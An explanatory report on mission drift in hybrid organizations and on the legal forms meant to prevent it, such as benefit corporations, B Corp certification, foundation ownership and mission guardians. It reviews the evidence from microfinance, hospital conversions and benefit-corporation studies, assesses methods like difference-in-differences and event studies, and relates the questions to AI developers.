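# Mission drift in hybrid and mission-locked organizations: the evidence, and what it suggests for AI developers

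## What is mission drift, and which legal forms are meant to prevent it?

Mission drift is a lasting shift of an organization's conduct away from its stated public purpose. It is mainly a concern for hybrid organizations, which pursue a public purpose and also earn commercial income or take investors' money. Examples include a bank that lends to poor villagers and an artificial intelligence (AI) company that promises to benefit humanity and raises billions of dollars from investors. Some hybrids adopt a mission lock, a legal arrangement meant to make the purpose hard for owners or managers to abandon. Whether a legal form can hold an organization to a public purpose despite financial pressure has become a more pressing question now that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, are public benefit corporations (PBCs). These are for-profit companies under Delaware law whose directors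 must weigh a public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. Other organizations tried similar arrangements long before them, and some have left decades of evidence.

### What counts as drift

The phrase "mission drift" spread through writing on social enterprises, businesses that try to solve a social problem by selling something. In 2011 Muhammad Yunus, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, accused several microfinance lenders of mission drift because he thought they had turned from serving the poor to seeking profit. *Anchors Aweigh*, by Grimes, Williams and Zhao, recounts that episode and offers a broader theory. It defines drift as a gap that outsiders perceive between what an organization does and what they think it stands for. The gap raises doubts about the organization's authenticity, but the same change can also make the organization look responsive to a changing world. Judgments of authenticity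 and responsiveness can vary independently.

Defining mission drift by perception makes it hard to tell whether a mission survived. The theory implies that leaders who coordinate a change and present it as an extension of the old purpose will face fewer charges of inauthenticity, so skilful drift would hardly count as drift. Grimes and colleagues give the example of Google, which moved from search into robotics and biotechnology. The public mostly saw these moves as enterprising, and co-founder Larry Page eventually suggested that the company had outgrown its mission statement. An organization's conduct is therefore a better test of drift than how people perceive it.

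A new mission statement is weak evidence of whether an organization has drifted from its mission. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, had long described the company's purpose as making the world more open and connected. In Grimes and colleagues' account, Facebook adopted a new statement about building community after critics had attacked its handling of users' data, so the new statement came after the conduct. An organization can also rewrite its statement without changing what it does.

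A change in an organization's conduct is harder to spot when its stated purpose stays the same. Wolf and Mair (2019), in *Purpose, Commitment and Coordination Around Small Wins*, describe the Quinoa school in Berlin, where fees from better-off families pay for children from poorer households. They point out, without accusing Quinoa of drifting, that a school of this kind could end up with a much higher share of well-off children than its founders intended. That shift could happen without any change to the school's stated purpose.

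Some changes of conduct are justified adaptations. Blockbuster, the video rental chain, launched online DVD rentals only in 2004, seven years after the founding of Netflix, and it tried to buy its main rival among the rental shops instead of changing its business. Blockbuster had no public purpose to protect, but a hybrid that refuses to change can fail in the same way, and then it can no longer serve its purpose. Wolf and Mair note that some scholars also use "drift" for the opposite problem, in which a hybrid pursues its social goals at the expense of the income it needs to survive. The Berlin school would be adapting if it raised its fees to avoid closing and kept as many free places as it could afford. The test is whether the people the organization promised to serve end up better off than they would under the realistic alternatives. This requires a guess about what would otherwise have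 happened, and managers who want to change course have a strong incentive to exaggerate how bad the alternative would be.

### How commercial pressure works

Pressure to drift often starts with dependence on a funder. Cornforth (2014), in *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises*, names two causes of drift: heavy reliance on one provider of resources and the competing demands of the different environments in which a hybrid operates. Managers who must return to the same investor or customer every year learn what that party will pay for and start to plan around it before anyone makes a demand. Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair (2014), in *The governance of social enterprises*, describe two difficulties for such managers, who must answer for both financial and social results and to several groups with different interests. Those groups have unequal power. Wolf and Mair, citing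 the same paper, note that investors can leave when they are dissatisfied, whereas beneficiaries often have nowhere else to go.

Grimes and colleagues propose a U-shaped relation between an organization's resources and its risk of mission drift. Organizations with little money to spare change course to suit their funders. Those with a great deal can afford to experiment outside their core business, as the internet company America Online did when its soaring share price let it buy Time Warner for $165 billion. Organizations whose resources roughly match their needs would then be the most likely to stick to their core business. The paper illustrates this proposition with examples but does not test it on data. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that an endowment or a large funding round will protect a mission by itself.

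Funders who are shareholders have more direct influence. Shareholders normally elect the directors, who choose the chief executive, set the pay for the job and can dismiss the person in it. A company can drift without anyone ordering it to abandon its purpose if directors who care mostly about returns keep promoting managers who deliver them. A sale can also cause drift quickly. In *Mission, governance, and accountability of benefit corporations*, Bandini, Boni and colleagues list a change of ownership among the routes to drift, because new owners may care less about the social mission than the old ones did.

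Managers and employees who own shares also have a financial reason to favor profit over the mission. Staff who joined for the mission would normally defend it, but if much of their pay comes in shares, they lose money whenever the company gives up profit for the public benefit. Directors who own shares may have the same incentive, but under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, owning the company's stock does not by itself give them a conflict of interest in deciding how to balance profit against the public benefit.

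Competition makes each concession look necessary, because a rival with no public purpose can put all its spare money into lower prices, higher salaries or faster growth, and the hybrid must match it or lose customers and staff. Growth also creates a measurement problem. *Social Enterprises and Growth*, a Stanford Social Innovation Review article on microcredit, explains this with two large lenders, SKS in India and Compartamos in Mexico. Managers at a small lender know who treats customers well, but those at a large one need figures on which to base targets and pay. They can count recovered loans and new customers every week, but they cannot easily measure whether borrowers' lives have improved. So the financial figures come to dominate, and employees work toward whatever earns them a bonus.

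*Micro Foundations of Mission Drift* looks for the causes of drift in individual employees' repeated emotional reactions to events that affect the mission and in their growing psychological distance from it. Like most of this literature, the paper offers hypotheses more than measurements. The mechanisms are plausible and consistent with one another, but they do not show how often hybrids drift. They do suggest why drift is hard to prevent with a mission lock. An organization can drift through hiring, pay and budgets without anyone deciding to abandon its purpose, and a rule against such a decision would not apply.

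### The forms, from weaker to stronger

The strength of a mission lock depends largely on who can enforce it and who must agree to end it. The ranking below is rough because the details of a charter or contract can move an arrangement up or down.

| Form | Who can enforce it | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Private certification | The certifying body, by withdrawing its mark | The company, by giving up the certificate |
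| Duty to balance interests | In Delaware, shareholders with a large enough stake | In Delaware, a majority of the voting stock, unless the charter asks for more |
| Control by a nonprofit or trust | Its board or trustees, through their votes; in the United States, also the state attorney general, who oversees charities | The same board or trustees, by selling or ceding control, sometimes only with official consent |
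| Independent directors with a veto | The directors, under a charter or contract | Whoever that document names: often the directors themselves or a large majority of shareholders |
| Conditions from a regulator | The regulator, if necessary in court | The regulator or a court; some conditions simply expire |

**Private certification.** The best-known certificate comes from B Lab, an American nonprofit founded in 2006. A company that meets its standard is a certified B Corp, and there were more than 9,500 of them in 2025, according to the law firm A&L Goodbody's *Evolving B Corp Certification*. The certificate rests on a contract between the company and B Lab. It is easily confused with benefit corporation status, a legal status that a company acquires by amending its founding documents and filing them with the state. B Lab's *Benefit Corporation vs. B Corp* (2023) explains that a corporation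 in a state with a benefit corporation law must adopt that status before it can be certified. A benefit corporation does not have to apply to B Lab.

Until 2026 a company needed at least 80 points on B Lab's assessment and had to recertify every three years. Critics complained that companies with poor records were getting through. *Certifying on the New B Lab Standards* (Brown, 2025) describes the new system, in which outside auditors check the company and the certificate lasts five years, with further audits in between. Before it can certify, the company must correct any major failure, such as having no method for setting fair wages for any staff. Benefit corporation law is less strict, since a benefit corporation has no performance standard to meet and reports on itself. B Lab therefore describes certification as the higher step. But the certificate protects a company's mission less securely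 than the legal status does. B Lab can do little more than withdraw the mark, and a company that finds the standard too expensive can let the certificate lapse. The legal status it adopted in the process of certifying remains until the shareholders vote to drop it.

**A duty to balance interests.** Promoters of the benefit corporation wanted to free directors from a duty to put stockholders first. A Delaware court applied such a duty in 2010, when it held that the directors of craigslist, the classified-advertising site, had to promote the company's value for its stockholders because they had chosen a for-profit form. Bandini and colleagues point out that some legal scholars deny that American directors must pursue profit alone. If those scholars are right, the new form adds less than its promoters suppose. Maryland passed the first benefit corporation law in 2010, and Delaware followed in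 2013. By 2026, 51 jurisdictions had such a law, according to McGraw Hill's *The Benefit Corporation Movement at 20* (2026).

Directors of a Delaware PBC must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit in its charter, but the Delaware Code does not set weights for them. A director satisfies the duty with a decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries of the public benefit, so a patient, a borrower or a neighbour of the factory cannot sue to enforce the balance. Only stockholders can sue, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. An investment fund can easily meet the threshold for a listed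 company. In an unlisted company worth $100 billion, 2% is $2 billion, and stockholders with that much invested seldom want the company to give up profit.

The company must report on its public benefit every two years, but only to its stockholders. B Lab's model law, which other states have drawn on, requires a public report every year against an outside standard, but not an audit. The model law also limits enforcement. Prince's *B Lab Statutory Model* reproduces the text, which lets the company itself, holders of 2% of a class of its shares and holders of 5% of a parent company sue, but rules out money damages for failing to pursue the benefit. Bandini and colleagues sent a survey to all Italian benefit corporations in 2020 and found that most had no mechanism for answering to stakeholders other than shareholders.

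Leaving the form has also become easier. A Delaware company at first needed the approval of 90% of the shares of every class to become a PBC or stop being one. To attract more companies to the form, the legislature lowered the threshold to two-thirds in 2015 and to a simple majority of the voting stock in 2020 (Potter Anderson, a law firm, *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations*, 2020). Founders who want to make leaving harder can still write a higher threshold into the charter.

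In a foundation-owned company, a charitable trust or foundation controls the business, usually by holding most of the votes. This protects the mission much more firmly than a duty to balance it against profit, because outside investors cannot outvote the charity. The protection still depends on the trustees. If the charity relies on the company's dividends, they have a financial interest too, and can bring commercial pressure to bear on the company. The charity also has to hold real control. Wolf and Mair cite studies of European social enterprises in which a for-profit business added a nonprofit arm mainly to signal good intentions to outsiders.

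**Independent directors with a veto.** The founders or a buyer agree to let certain directors block particular decisions. These directors are one kind of mission guardian, meaning someone whom investors do not choose and who can override them to protect a mission. The ice-cream maker Ben and Jerry's obtained such a board when Unilever bought it in 2000, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have added guardians to the PBC form. A veto covers only the matters in the agreement, and guardians may need money and lawyers to defend it. Investors may also hold an investor termination right, which lets a large majority of shareholders remove the guardians or end their role.

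**Conditions from a regulator.** A conversion is a change from nonprofit to for-profit ownership. When a nonprofit hospital or insurer proposes one, a state official may be able to refuse it or attach conditions, such as requiring the buyer to keep an emergency department open for a number of years. This is the strongest form in one respect, because neither owners nor managers can end the conditions. However, an official must have the staff and the will to check compliance, and conditions with an end date offer no protection after that date.

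### Too little restraint, or too much

A legal form can fail by restraining a company too little, so that the company keeps its title and publishes its reports but behaves as it would have without them. Wolf and Mair cite a warning in earlier research that legally adequate governance and poor governance increasingly occur together. They also cite evidence that social enterprises under legal mandates often fall into routine compliance, which crowds out strategic thinking and new ideas.

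A strong form can fail in the opposite way, by provoking a reaction that defeats the mission. Investors may refuse to fund a company whose guardians can overrule them, and a rival with no public purpose may take its place. An owner who cannot get past the guardians may try to replace them, cut the budget or sell the business. The disputes between Ben and Jerry's board and its parent company illustrate this danger. Investor termination rights are a compromise, in which investors accept guardians because a large enough majority can remove them. The size of that majority matters a good deal, because if a handful of large shareholders can reach it together, they can end the restraint as soon as it starts to cost them money.

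## How can a study show that a legal form protected a mission?

To show that a legal form protected a mission, a study has to estimate how the same organization would have behaved without it. Nobody can observe that, so researchers usually compare the organization with its own past or with similar organizations.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

The easiest comparison is with an organization's own past. California Healthline's *For-Profit Conversions* describes a study of 17 California hospitals that for-profit companies bought between 1980 and 1992. The researchers compared the hospitals' unpaid care in the three years before each purchase with the three years after. This method can't separate the effect of the new owner from the effects of other changes in those years, such as a recession or a new insurance rule.

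The years before a conversion are also unusual. Sloan, in *Hospital Ownership Conversions*, reviews case studies of 16 hospitals that changed ownership in the 1990s, and all but one reported that they were in financial trouble or expected to be. If a hospital was already cutting its care for the poor, a before-and-after comparison can make the conversion look responsible for a decline that began earlier. If the hospital was at a low point and would have recovered anyway, the comparison can make the new owner look responsible for the recovery. Sloan adds that a hospital might have closed if it had not converted. The number of US community hospitals fell from 5,830 in 1980 to 4,956 in 1999, so even if care got worse after a sale, it may still have been better than having no hospital.

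Another problem is that companies that adopt a benefit form may have been more committed to a public purpose from the start. This is a selection effect, a difference caused by which organizations adopt a form rather than by the form itself. *B Corp certification and its impact on organizations over time* examines four small and medium-sized Brazilian companies that earned high scores on B Lab's assessment for things they already did, and made no plans afterwards to raise those scores. In these four companies, certification seems to have reflected an existing commitment more than it created one.

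Comparing adopters with other companies at a single date does not remove the selection effect. *Job Quality and Employer Practices* (Congdon, Odumosu and Scott, 2025), which B Lab funded, matched 1,746 American B Corps with companies of similar size, industry and region that had filled in B Lab's assessment without becoming certified. The comparison group included only companies that had an ordinary legal form and did not report weighing social and environmental impact in their decisions. The two groups therefore differ in commitment as well as certification, and either could explain a difference in results. Other flaws may bias the comparison against the B Corps. Nobody had verified the comparison companies' answers, which may make those companies look better than they are, and a company that volunteers for such an assessment is probably not typical. A fairer test compares companies that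 have just adopted a form with others that will adopt it a year later, since both groups chose it, but it can only detect effects that appear within that year.

Failed organizations also drop out of the data. Congdon and colleagues studied companies that held the certificate in May 2024, so their B Corp group excluded any company that had given it up by then. This makes certification look more protective than it is. In *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?*, Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002) lost track of a few hospitals that merged or closed. Such losses can hide the disadvantages of a strong mission lock, because a hybrid that could not raise money under its lock may have closed before anyone measured it.

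### Comparing one change with another

The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in organizations that switched legal form with the change in similar ones that did not. Suppose a group of nonprofit hospitals converts to for-profit ownership, and their charity care (free treatment for patients who cannot pay) falls from 5% to 4% of spending. At similar hospitals that stay nonprofit, charity care falls from 5% to 4.5%.

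| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converting hospitals | 5% | 4% | −1 point |
| Similar hospitals | 5% | 4.5% | −0.5 points |
| Estimated effect of conversion | | | −0.5 points |

In a before-and-after comparison, the full one-point drop would have looked like an effect of the conversion. Difference-in-differences subtracts the half point that the converting hospitals would presumably have lost anyway.

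The estimate is correct only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount had nobody converted. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025) call this assumption parallel trends in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*. As Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) explain in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, the method tolerates a selection effect as long as it is the same size before and after the change. The estimate is therefore still correct if the converting hospitals had always provided more charity care, but not if their charity care was already declining relative to the other hospitals. If charity care at the converting hospitals would have fallen to 4.2% without any sale, the conversion reduced it by only 0.2 points.

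The reasons for converting therefore matter. *Selection and parallel trends* (Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich, 2022) shows that when organizations can choose to convert on any basis, including what they know about their own future, the parallel trends assumption holds only if every organization would have changed by the same amount without converting. Hospital trustees who sell because they foresee bad years are acting on that kind of knowledge.

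Researchers usually check whether the groups moved together in earlier years. Picone and colleagues, who studied deaths among elderly patients, estimated death rates separately for several periods before and after each conversion, starting five or more years before it. This should have revealed a decline in quality that was already under way. However, the 133 hospitals in their sample that became for-profit had only 2,592 admissions, about 20 each over 12 years, so a modest earlier decline could have gone undetected. Roth and colleagues warn that such checks often have little power to detect a difference. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) also points out that parallel trends in the past are neither necessary nor sufficient for the assumption to hold.

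Picone and colleagues also looked at 81 hospitals that moved away from for-profit ownership. Sloan notes that any change of owner brings new managers and some upheaval, especially in the first few years. If patients do worse after hospitals become for-profit, but not after hospitals give up for-profit status, upheaval alone is a poor explanation for the decline.

The choice of starting year can also bias the estimate. If the converting hospitals in the example had already cut charity care to 4.6% to attract a buyer, and the study used that year as its baseline, the measured effect would shrink from −0.5 to −0.1 points. The sale may also affect the comparison hospitals. Sloan cites evidence that nonprofit hospitals behave more like profit-seekers when they compete with for-profit ones. In that case, conversions cause part of the comparison group's decline, and the study understates the harm.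 But if the converted hospital turns away uninsured patients and they go to its neighbours, the neighbours' charity care rises and the study overstates the harm.

The choice of units can even reverse the result. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) shows that trends that are parallel on one scale are usually not parallel on another. Suppose charity care falls from 5% to 4.6% at the converting hospitals and from 2% to 1.8% at the comparison hospitals. The comparison hospitals have lost 0.2 points, or a tenth of their charity care. If the converting hospitals would also have lost 0.2 points without conversion, they would have ended at 4.8%, so conversion reduced charity care. A loss of a tenth would have left them at 4.5%, which would mean that conversion increased it. This problem is avoided when the two groups start at similar levels, as in the first example.

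Older studies in particular have another problem. Hospitals converted and states passed benefit corporation laws in different years. For a long time researchers put all such cases into a single regression, which Baker and colleagues report can give an estimate with the wrong sign when the effects vary. According to Roth and colleagues, this happens partly because the regression uses organizations that have already changed as a comparison group for those that change later.

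### What a share price can measure

An event study estimates how a piece of news changed a company's share price, after removing general market movements. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, gives the basic formula:

*abnormal return = actual return − return predicted from the market*

In the most common version, the predicted return is α + β × the market's return. The researcher estimates α and β from the company's past share prices, typically over several months before the news. If a company has an α of about zero and a β of 1.2, its shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market. Suppose the market rises by 1% on the day the company announces a change of legal form, but the company's shares fall by 2%. The predicted return is 1.2%, so the abnormal return is −3.2%.

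An event study works only for companies with traded shares, and it depends on investors reacting quickly and sensibly and on the researcher choosing the right date. *Event study methods in corporate governance studies* (2023) recommends using the day the market first learns the news and keeping the period studied around it as short as possible. For a company that becomes a benefit corporation, that is more likely to be the day the board announces its plan than the day of a shareholder vote that investors already expect to pass.

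A share price measures what investors expect to gain, not whether the company serves its mission. In the invented example, the fall of 3.2% might mean that investors expect the company to give up profit for the public, in which case the new form has force. It might also mean that they expect managers to use their new freedom for themselves. If the price didn't react, the form could have no force, or investors could think that serving the public will be profitable. *Corporate goodness and shareholder wealth* found both positive and negative reactions to news about companies' social conduct. Shareholders tended to welcome efforts to repair earlier harm, but social projects lowered the value of their shares when managers were more likely to be serving their own interests.

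The same limit applies to the best-known event study of a mission-locked company. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) reports that Hershey's shares jumped in 2002 when the charitable trust that controls the chocolate maker proposed to sell its stake, and fell when the trust abandoned the plan. According to Harvard Law School's *When sweet charity became bittersweet*, Klick and Sitkoff concluded that blocking the sale left society as a whole worse off. That conclusion also depends on how much a sale would have harmed Hershey's workers and home town, which the share price does not measure.

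### Stand-ins for the mission

Few missions can be measured directly, so studies use proxies. Microfinance researchers often use average loan size, on the assumption that poorer people borrow less. CGAP's *Commercialization and Mission Drift* (2001), from a microfinance research group housed at the World Bank, asked whether commercial lenders in Latin America made larger loans because they had drifted or because their customers' businesses had grown. CGAP's *What's the Impact of Loan Size in Microfinance?* accepts loan size as a very rough guide to poverty but calls it a serious mistake to treat a rising average as proof of drift. First loans are small mainly because the lender does not yet trust the borrower. If 100 poor borrowers repay $100 each and then qualify for $150, the average rises by half without anyone losing access. If the lender then adds 50 better-off customers who borrow $600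 each, the average reaches $300, but the same 100 poor people still have their loans, perhaps subsidized by the new customers. Counting poor borrowers, using a short survey of household conditions, comes closer to measuring the mission.

Hospital studies often use uncompensated care, which combines charity care with bad debt, the bills that patients were expected to pay but didn't. A hospital can stop offering free treatment, bill the same patients, fail to collect, and report the same total as before. Charity care can also fall as a share of a hospital's budget without any cut in spending. If a hospital keeps spending $5 million on charity care while its budget grows from $100 million to $125 million, the share falls from 5% to 4%. The spending itself can fall because a subsidized clinic has opened nearby and fewer uninsured patients come to the hospital.

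Using several measures helps. The Commonwealth Fund's *A Statistical Analysis of the Impact of Nonprofit Hospital Conversions* (2001) describes a study that also recorded prices, unprofitable services and community representation on hospital boards. But managers who want to save money quietly will cut what outsiders cannot see, so Picone and colleagues tracked deaths up to a year after admission. Deaths after discharge are much harder for outsiders to monitor than deaths in the hospital, which are easy to blame on it.

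Published benefit reports are weak evidence of how a company behaves, because the company usually writes its own report and chooses what to count. Scores based on the length or detail of these reports may mostly reflect the size of each company's communications staff. A company that fails to publish a report has neglected a duty, but it may have treated its workers and customers no worse than a company that publishes on time.

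Safety spending, an obvious measure for judging AI developers, has similar defects. A company can relabel ordinary work as safety work, and some safety work, such as stopping a chatbot from insulting customers, would make commercial sense without any public mission. Higher spending may also be a response to greater danger, as when a factory doubles its safety budget because it has started to handle explosives. It would be more informative to know whether the company delayed or gave up something profitable because its safety staff objected, but companies seldom publish that.

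### What a single case can establish

Some mission locks are so rare that no comparison group exists, and the evidence is a handful of case histories. A case can show that something is possible, so one company that abandoned its purpose under a certain kind of charter is enough to refute a claim that such charters always work. A good case study can also show how a decision came about, by tracing who proposed it, who objected and what legal power they used. Sloan values such work because outcome statistics show only indirectly how decisions are made, but admits that it gives an impression rather than a test. People whose decisions turned out badly are also reluctant to let researchers study those decisions.

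A single case cannot show how often a legal form works, and the known cases are not a fair sample. Public fights attract journalists and lawyers, but there is almost no record of a veto that works because managers never propose anything the guardians would block, or of slow drift that nobody contests. The timing of a study also matters. Sloan describes case studies of three teaching hospitals whose educational work survived their sale to for-profit chains. All three were doing well financially at the time, and the researchers warned that the hospitals' missions could change under financial stress.

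Case studies are stronger when they include a comparison. One team that Sloan reviews went back to the 16 hospitals that had changed ownership and compared how they made decisions with 22 similar hospitals that had not. When no such comparison is possible, the most useful cases are those in which the mission clearly conflicted with money the organization needed, and documents from the time record what each side wanted. If guardians then used a legal power and the owners gave way, the legal form probably protected the mission. But this outcome is little evidence for the form if the owners would have given way anyway because customers were angry or a regulator was about to step in.

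## Do benefit corporations behave differently from ordinary companies?

Benefit corporations differ somewhat from ordinary companies, but there is little evidence that the legal form is the reason. Researchers have counted benefit reports, traced investors' money and checked which companies are still in business. They have done much less to measure what these companies do for workers, neighbours or the environment. Most of the research that does measure this compares benefit corporations with other companies without showing what either group was like before the legal form was adopted.

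Benefit corporations are hard to count. The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* (2026), from New York University's law school, confirmed close to 7,000 from public records in 13 jurisdictions. More than 3,000 of these were in Colorado, but only about 1,000 of those were in good standing with the state. In 16 other states, including Delaware, the researchers found some benefit corporations but no complete public list. Without complete lists, researchers can't calculate what share of all benefit corporations obey the law, so studies of compliance cover small groups.

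### How many publish their benefit reports

Early benefit corporations had a very low rate of compliance with the requirement to produce benefit reports. Murray (2015), in *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, looked for reports from 123 benefit corporations formed by the end of 2012 in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia. In July 2014, 100 of them were still active, and only eight had a report. Murray had expected between 30% and 60% to comply. Of the 24 active companies without a website, two admitted they had never produced a report and 22 did not reply. Some of the 22 may have been dormant, but excluding all 22 raises the compliance rate only to about 10%. None of the four states required companies to file the report with the state or set a penalty for not producing one.

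Cetindamar (2018), in *Designed by law*, studied 151 companies in 12 states that became benefit corporations between 2010 and 2012. Only 15 had put a report online, and emails to the others produced 19 more. In both samples, about one company in ten had a report that the public could easily find. The samples cover much the same years and probably share some companies, so they are not fully independent.

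Half of the reports that Cetindamar did obtain were five pages or shorter, and only 14% described the company's activities in detail with plenty of data. Of the 151 companies, 68 had left the statement of public benefit in their founding documents blank. The outdoor clothing company Patagonia, by contrast, used its change of legal form to expand its mission statement to six paragraphs on matters such as water use, toxic waste and product repair. A determined founder can use the form to make specific promises, but the early laws did little to make other founders do so.

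Recent figures are incomplete. The Minnesota Secretary of State's *Public Benefit Corporation Annual Reports 2025* (2025) lists 87 companies that filed a report for 2024, but doesn't give the number required to file. Minnesota is unusually strict. Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (2025), a company that fails to file can lose its benefit status, and if the failure was intentional, shareholders can demand fair value for their shares. Four of the 87 companies are marked "reinstatement", which suggests that the state does revoke benefit status.

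New Hampshire looks more like the early studies. According to NH Business Review's *B Corp's paperwork puzzle*, more than two dozen of the state's roughly 60 benefit corporations were well past the deadline for their first report, and the rest were too new to owe one. The 60 included pizza shops, convenience stores and companies set up to buy Dunkin' Donuts franchises. Hardly any had mentioned a social or environmental purpose when they incorporated, and the magazine questioned whether some of the owners had meant to choose the form. Some of the missing reports may therefore reflect confusion over paperwork rather than broken promises. They are still evidence of weak enforcement, because the state would have found the mistakes if it had checked.

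A published impact report can also omit the company's public purposes, as happened with 13% of Italian benefit companies in an analysis described by the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. In Delaware, the most important state for large American companies, outsiders cannot check whether a report exists, because a public benefit corporation only has to send it to its stockholders.

### Who invests in benefit corporations

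If the PBC form seriously limited profits, investors would probably avoid it. In *The Future or Fancy?*, Dorff, Hicks and Solomon (2021) found 295 Delaware PBCs that had raised early-stage money between 2013 and 2019, totaling more than $2.5 billion in 707 funding rounds. Much of it came from ordinary venture capital (VC) firms, which buy stakes in young companies hoping to sell them later at a large profit. Only one of the ten investors involved in the largest sums was an impact investor, which seeks social results as well as a return.

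But PBCs received less money per round. Dorff and colleagues compared 345 of the rounds with almost 22,000 rounds in which the same investors backed ordinary companies. The gap was small for very young companies and large for older ones.

| Stage of funding | Median round, PBCs | Median round, ordinary companies |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator or incubator | $85,000 | $120,000 |
| Seed | $1.6 million | $1.82 million |
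| Early VC | $4.52 million | $7.05 million |
| Later VC | $5 million | $21 million |

Investors may have limited how much they put into an unfamiliar legal form, or the PBCs may have been in businesses that needed less capital. The figure for later rounds rests on only 75 deals with PBCs. The sample also included only companies that had found investors, so it could not show whether PBCs had more trouble finding them.

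Chen and Mezzanotti (2026), in *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, linked Delaware's company records to a database of venture capital deals. Among startups founded between 2013 and 2021, 11.2% of public benefit corporations (PBCs) raised venture capital within three years, compared with 5.6% of ordinary companies. The PBC form therefore does not prevent companies from raising venture capital.

The finding that PBCs raise money at twice the usual rate overstates the advantage of starting out as one. It includes companies that became PBCs later, and an unusually high share of these converts, 372 of 943, raised VC money at some point. When Chen and Mezzanotti left out the converts and compared startups founded in the same year, the gap shrank to 2.9 percentage points. That still makes a PBC about 50% more likely than the average startup to raise VC money. The gap was 2.7 points after they also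 adjusted for industry and home state, and 2.1 points when they ignored deals that involved impact investors. The adjustment for industry is rough because an AI model predicted each company's industry, mostly from its name, and was right only 72% of the time in a test. Some of the remaining gap could therefore exist because PBCs are more common in industries that VC firms like.

Chen and Mezzanotti also found that PBCs' deals were slightly larger on average, at $20.3 million against $18.8 million for other companies, whereas Dorff and colleagues had found that PBCs raised much smaller rounds. The newer study covers two more years and compares PBCs with a broader group of companies. Venture capital averages also depend heavily on a few very large deals, so neither result is a good guide to a typical PBC.

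The timing of conversions suggests that VC firms do not dislike PBCs, as Chen and Mezzanotti argue. Nearly 80% of the converts that raised VC money changed form in the same quarter as their first VC investment or later, when the investors usually had enough power to block the change. Investors would also be likely to allow the change if they thought it would cost them very little.

### Do investors care about the mission?

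PBCs might attract money because they are better businesses or because some investors want to support a public purpose. Chen and Mezzanotti looked for events that changed what investors wanted without changing the companies, in order to separate these explanations.

One such event is the launch of an impact fund, which they define as a fund whose description mentions impact investing. VC firms became 13 percentage points more likely to invest in at least one PBC in a given year after they raised an impact fund. Ordinary VC funds can also invest in PBCs, so if PBCs were simply better investments, raising an impact fund should not have changed how often firms bought them. The estimate compares each firm with its own past and adjusts for changes that affected all firms in the same year. But a firm that launches an impact fund has probably already decided to invest differently, so the launch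 may reflect that decision rather than cause the increase.

State laws provide a better test, because VC firms do not control when the laws pass. More than 20 states have restricted public pension funds from considering environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors in their investments. These funds supply over 30% of the money that VC firms raise. The laws do not mention PBCs, and a pension fund may still back one if it expects a good return. Chen and Mezzanotti used difference-in-differences to compare startups in states that passed such laws with startups elsewhere. After a law passed, the share of startups seeking investment that incorporated as PBCs fell by 0.9 percentage points, compared with an overall average of 1.4%. The PBC share of VC deals also fell by 0.9 points, compared with an average of 1.2%. Before the laws passed, there was no significant difference in trend between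 the two groups of states.

These effects are large and fit the idea that PBCs depend on investors with social goals, but they do not quite prove it. Anti-ESG laws tend to arrive with a wider political campaign, and founders in those states may have avoided the PBC label to stay out of the argument, whatever their investors wanted. If state policy directly affected these companies' business prospects, one might expect pro-ESG laws to make PBCs more common, but Chen and Mezzanotti point out that they did not. This is a weak check because, as they also note, most of those laws only require disclosure or restrict investment in polluting industries.

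Even if investors care about the mission, their investment does not show that companies follow it. Investors rely on a promise, and they may be no better able than anyone else to check whether the company keeps it. Chen and Mezzanotti say that success in attracting investors does not imply that PBCs operate differently.

### Conduct, pay and growth

In the study's only test of conduct, public benefit corporations (PBCs) were more likely than other startups to file patents on green technology, but no more likely to file patents in general. This is a real difference in behavior, and it is harder to fake than a statement in a benefit report. But founders who already plan to develop clean technology have a good reason to choose the PBC form, so a selection effect could explain the whole difference.

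The same problem affects a large research project in Italy, which has its own version of the benefit corporation. The University of Padua's *Società Benefit in Italia* (2025) reports that 20% of Italian benefit companies put more than 5% of their turnover into social and environmental projects, compared with 6% of other companies. Benefit companies were also about twice as likely to consider social and environmental effects in all their decisions (48% against 23%).

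Osservatorio Benefit's *Società Benefit* (2026) reports that benefit companies' turnover grew by 14.6% between 2022 and 2024, compared with 5.3% for other companies. Benefit companies also paid about €3,000 more per employee. Startmag's *How, Where, and Why Benefit Corporations Grow. Infocamere Report* adds that more than 60% of benefit companies took on extra staff over the period, a share 15 percentage points higher than among other companies.

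Prosperous, well-run companies can more easily pay higher wages and take on the work of changing their legal form, which is a more likely explanation for these differences than the legal form itself. A difference-in-differences study of pay could help distinguish between the two explanations. The organizations behind the research include Assobenefit, the association of Italian benefit companies, which has an interest in good results.

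Evidence about certified B Corps has similar weaknesses. B Lab's *A Year of Impact in Motion* states that B Corps are 2.8 times as likely as other companies to publish impact reports and 1.8 times as likely to offer employees stock options and fair pay. But companies had to score well on practices like these to be certified, so selection could explain these differences too.

Some studies follow B Corps' finances over time. *Social Mission and Startup Survival* (Staples and Sharma, 2026) summarizes two from 2024. Asma-Arikan and Tosun found that B Corps performed about as well as other companies or worse, depending on how they were financed. Bringas-Fernández and colleagues found that B Corps did worse for a short time after certification and that the gap then narrowed. The temporary dip might have come from spending money on treating people better, or just from the cost of getting certified.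 Neither result shows whether workers or the environment benefited.

B Lab's stricter new standards will make it harder to apply older findings to today's B Corps. If weaker companies leave because they cannot meet the new requirements, the remaining B Corps will look better on average even if none has improved.

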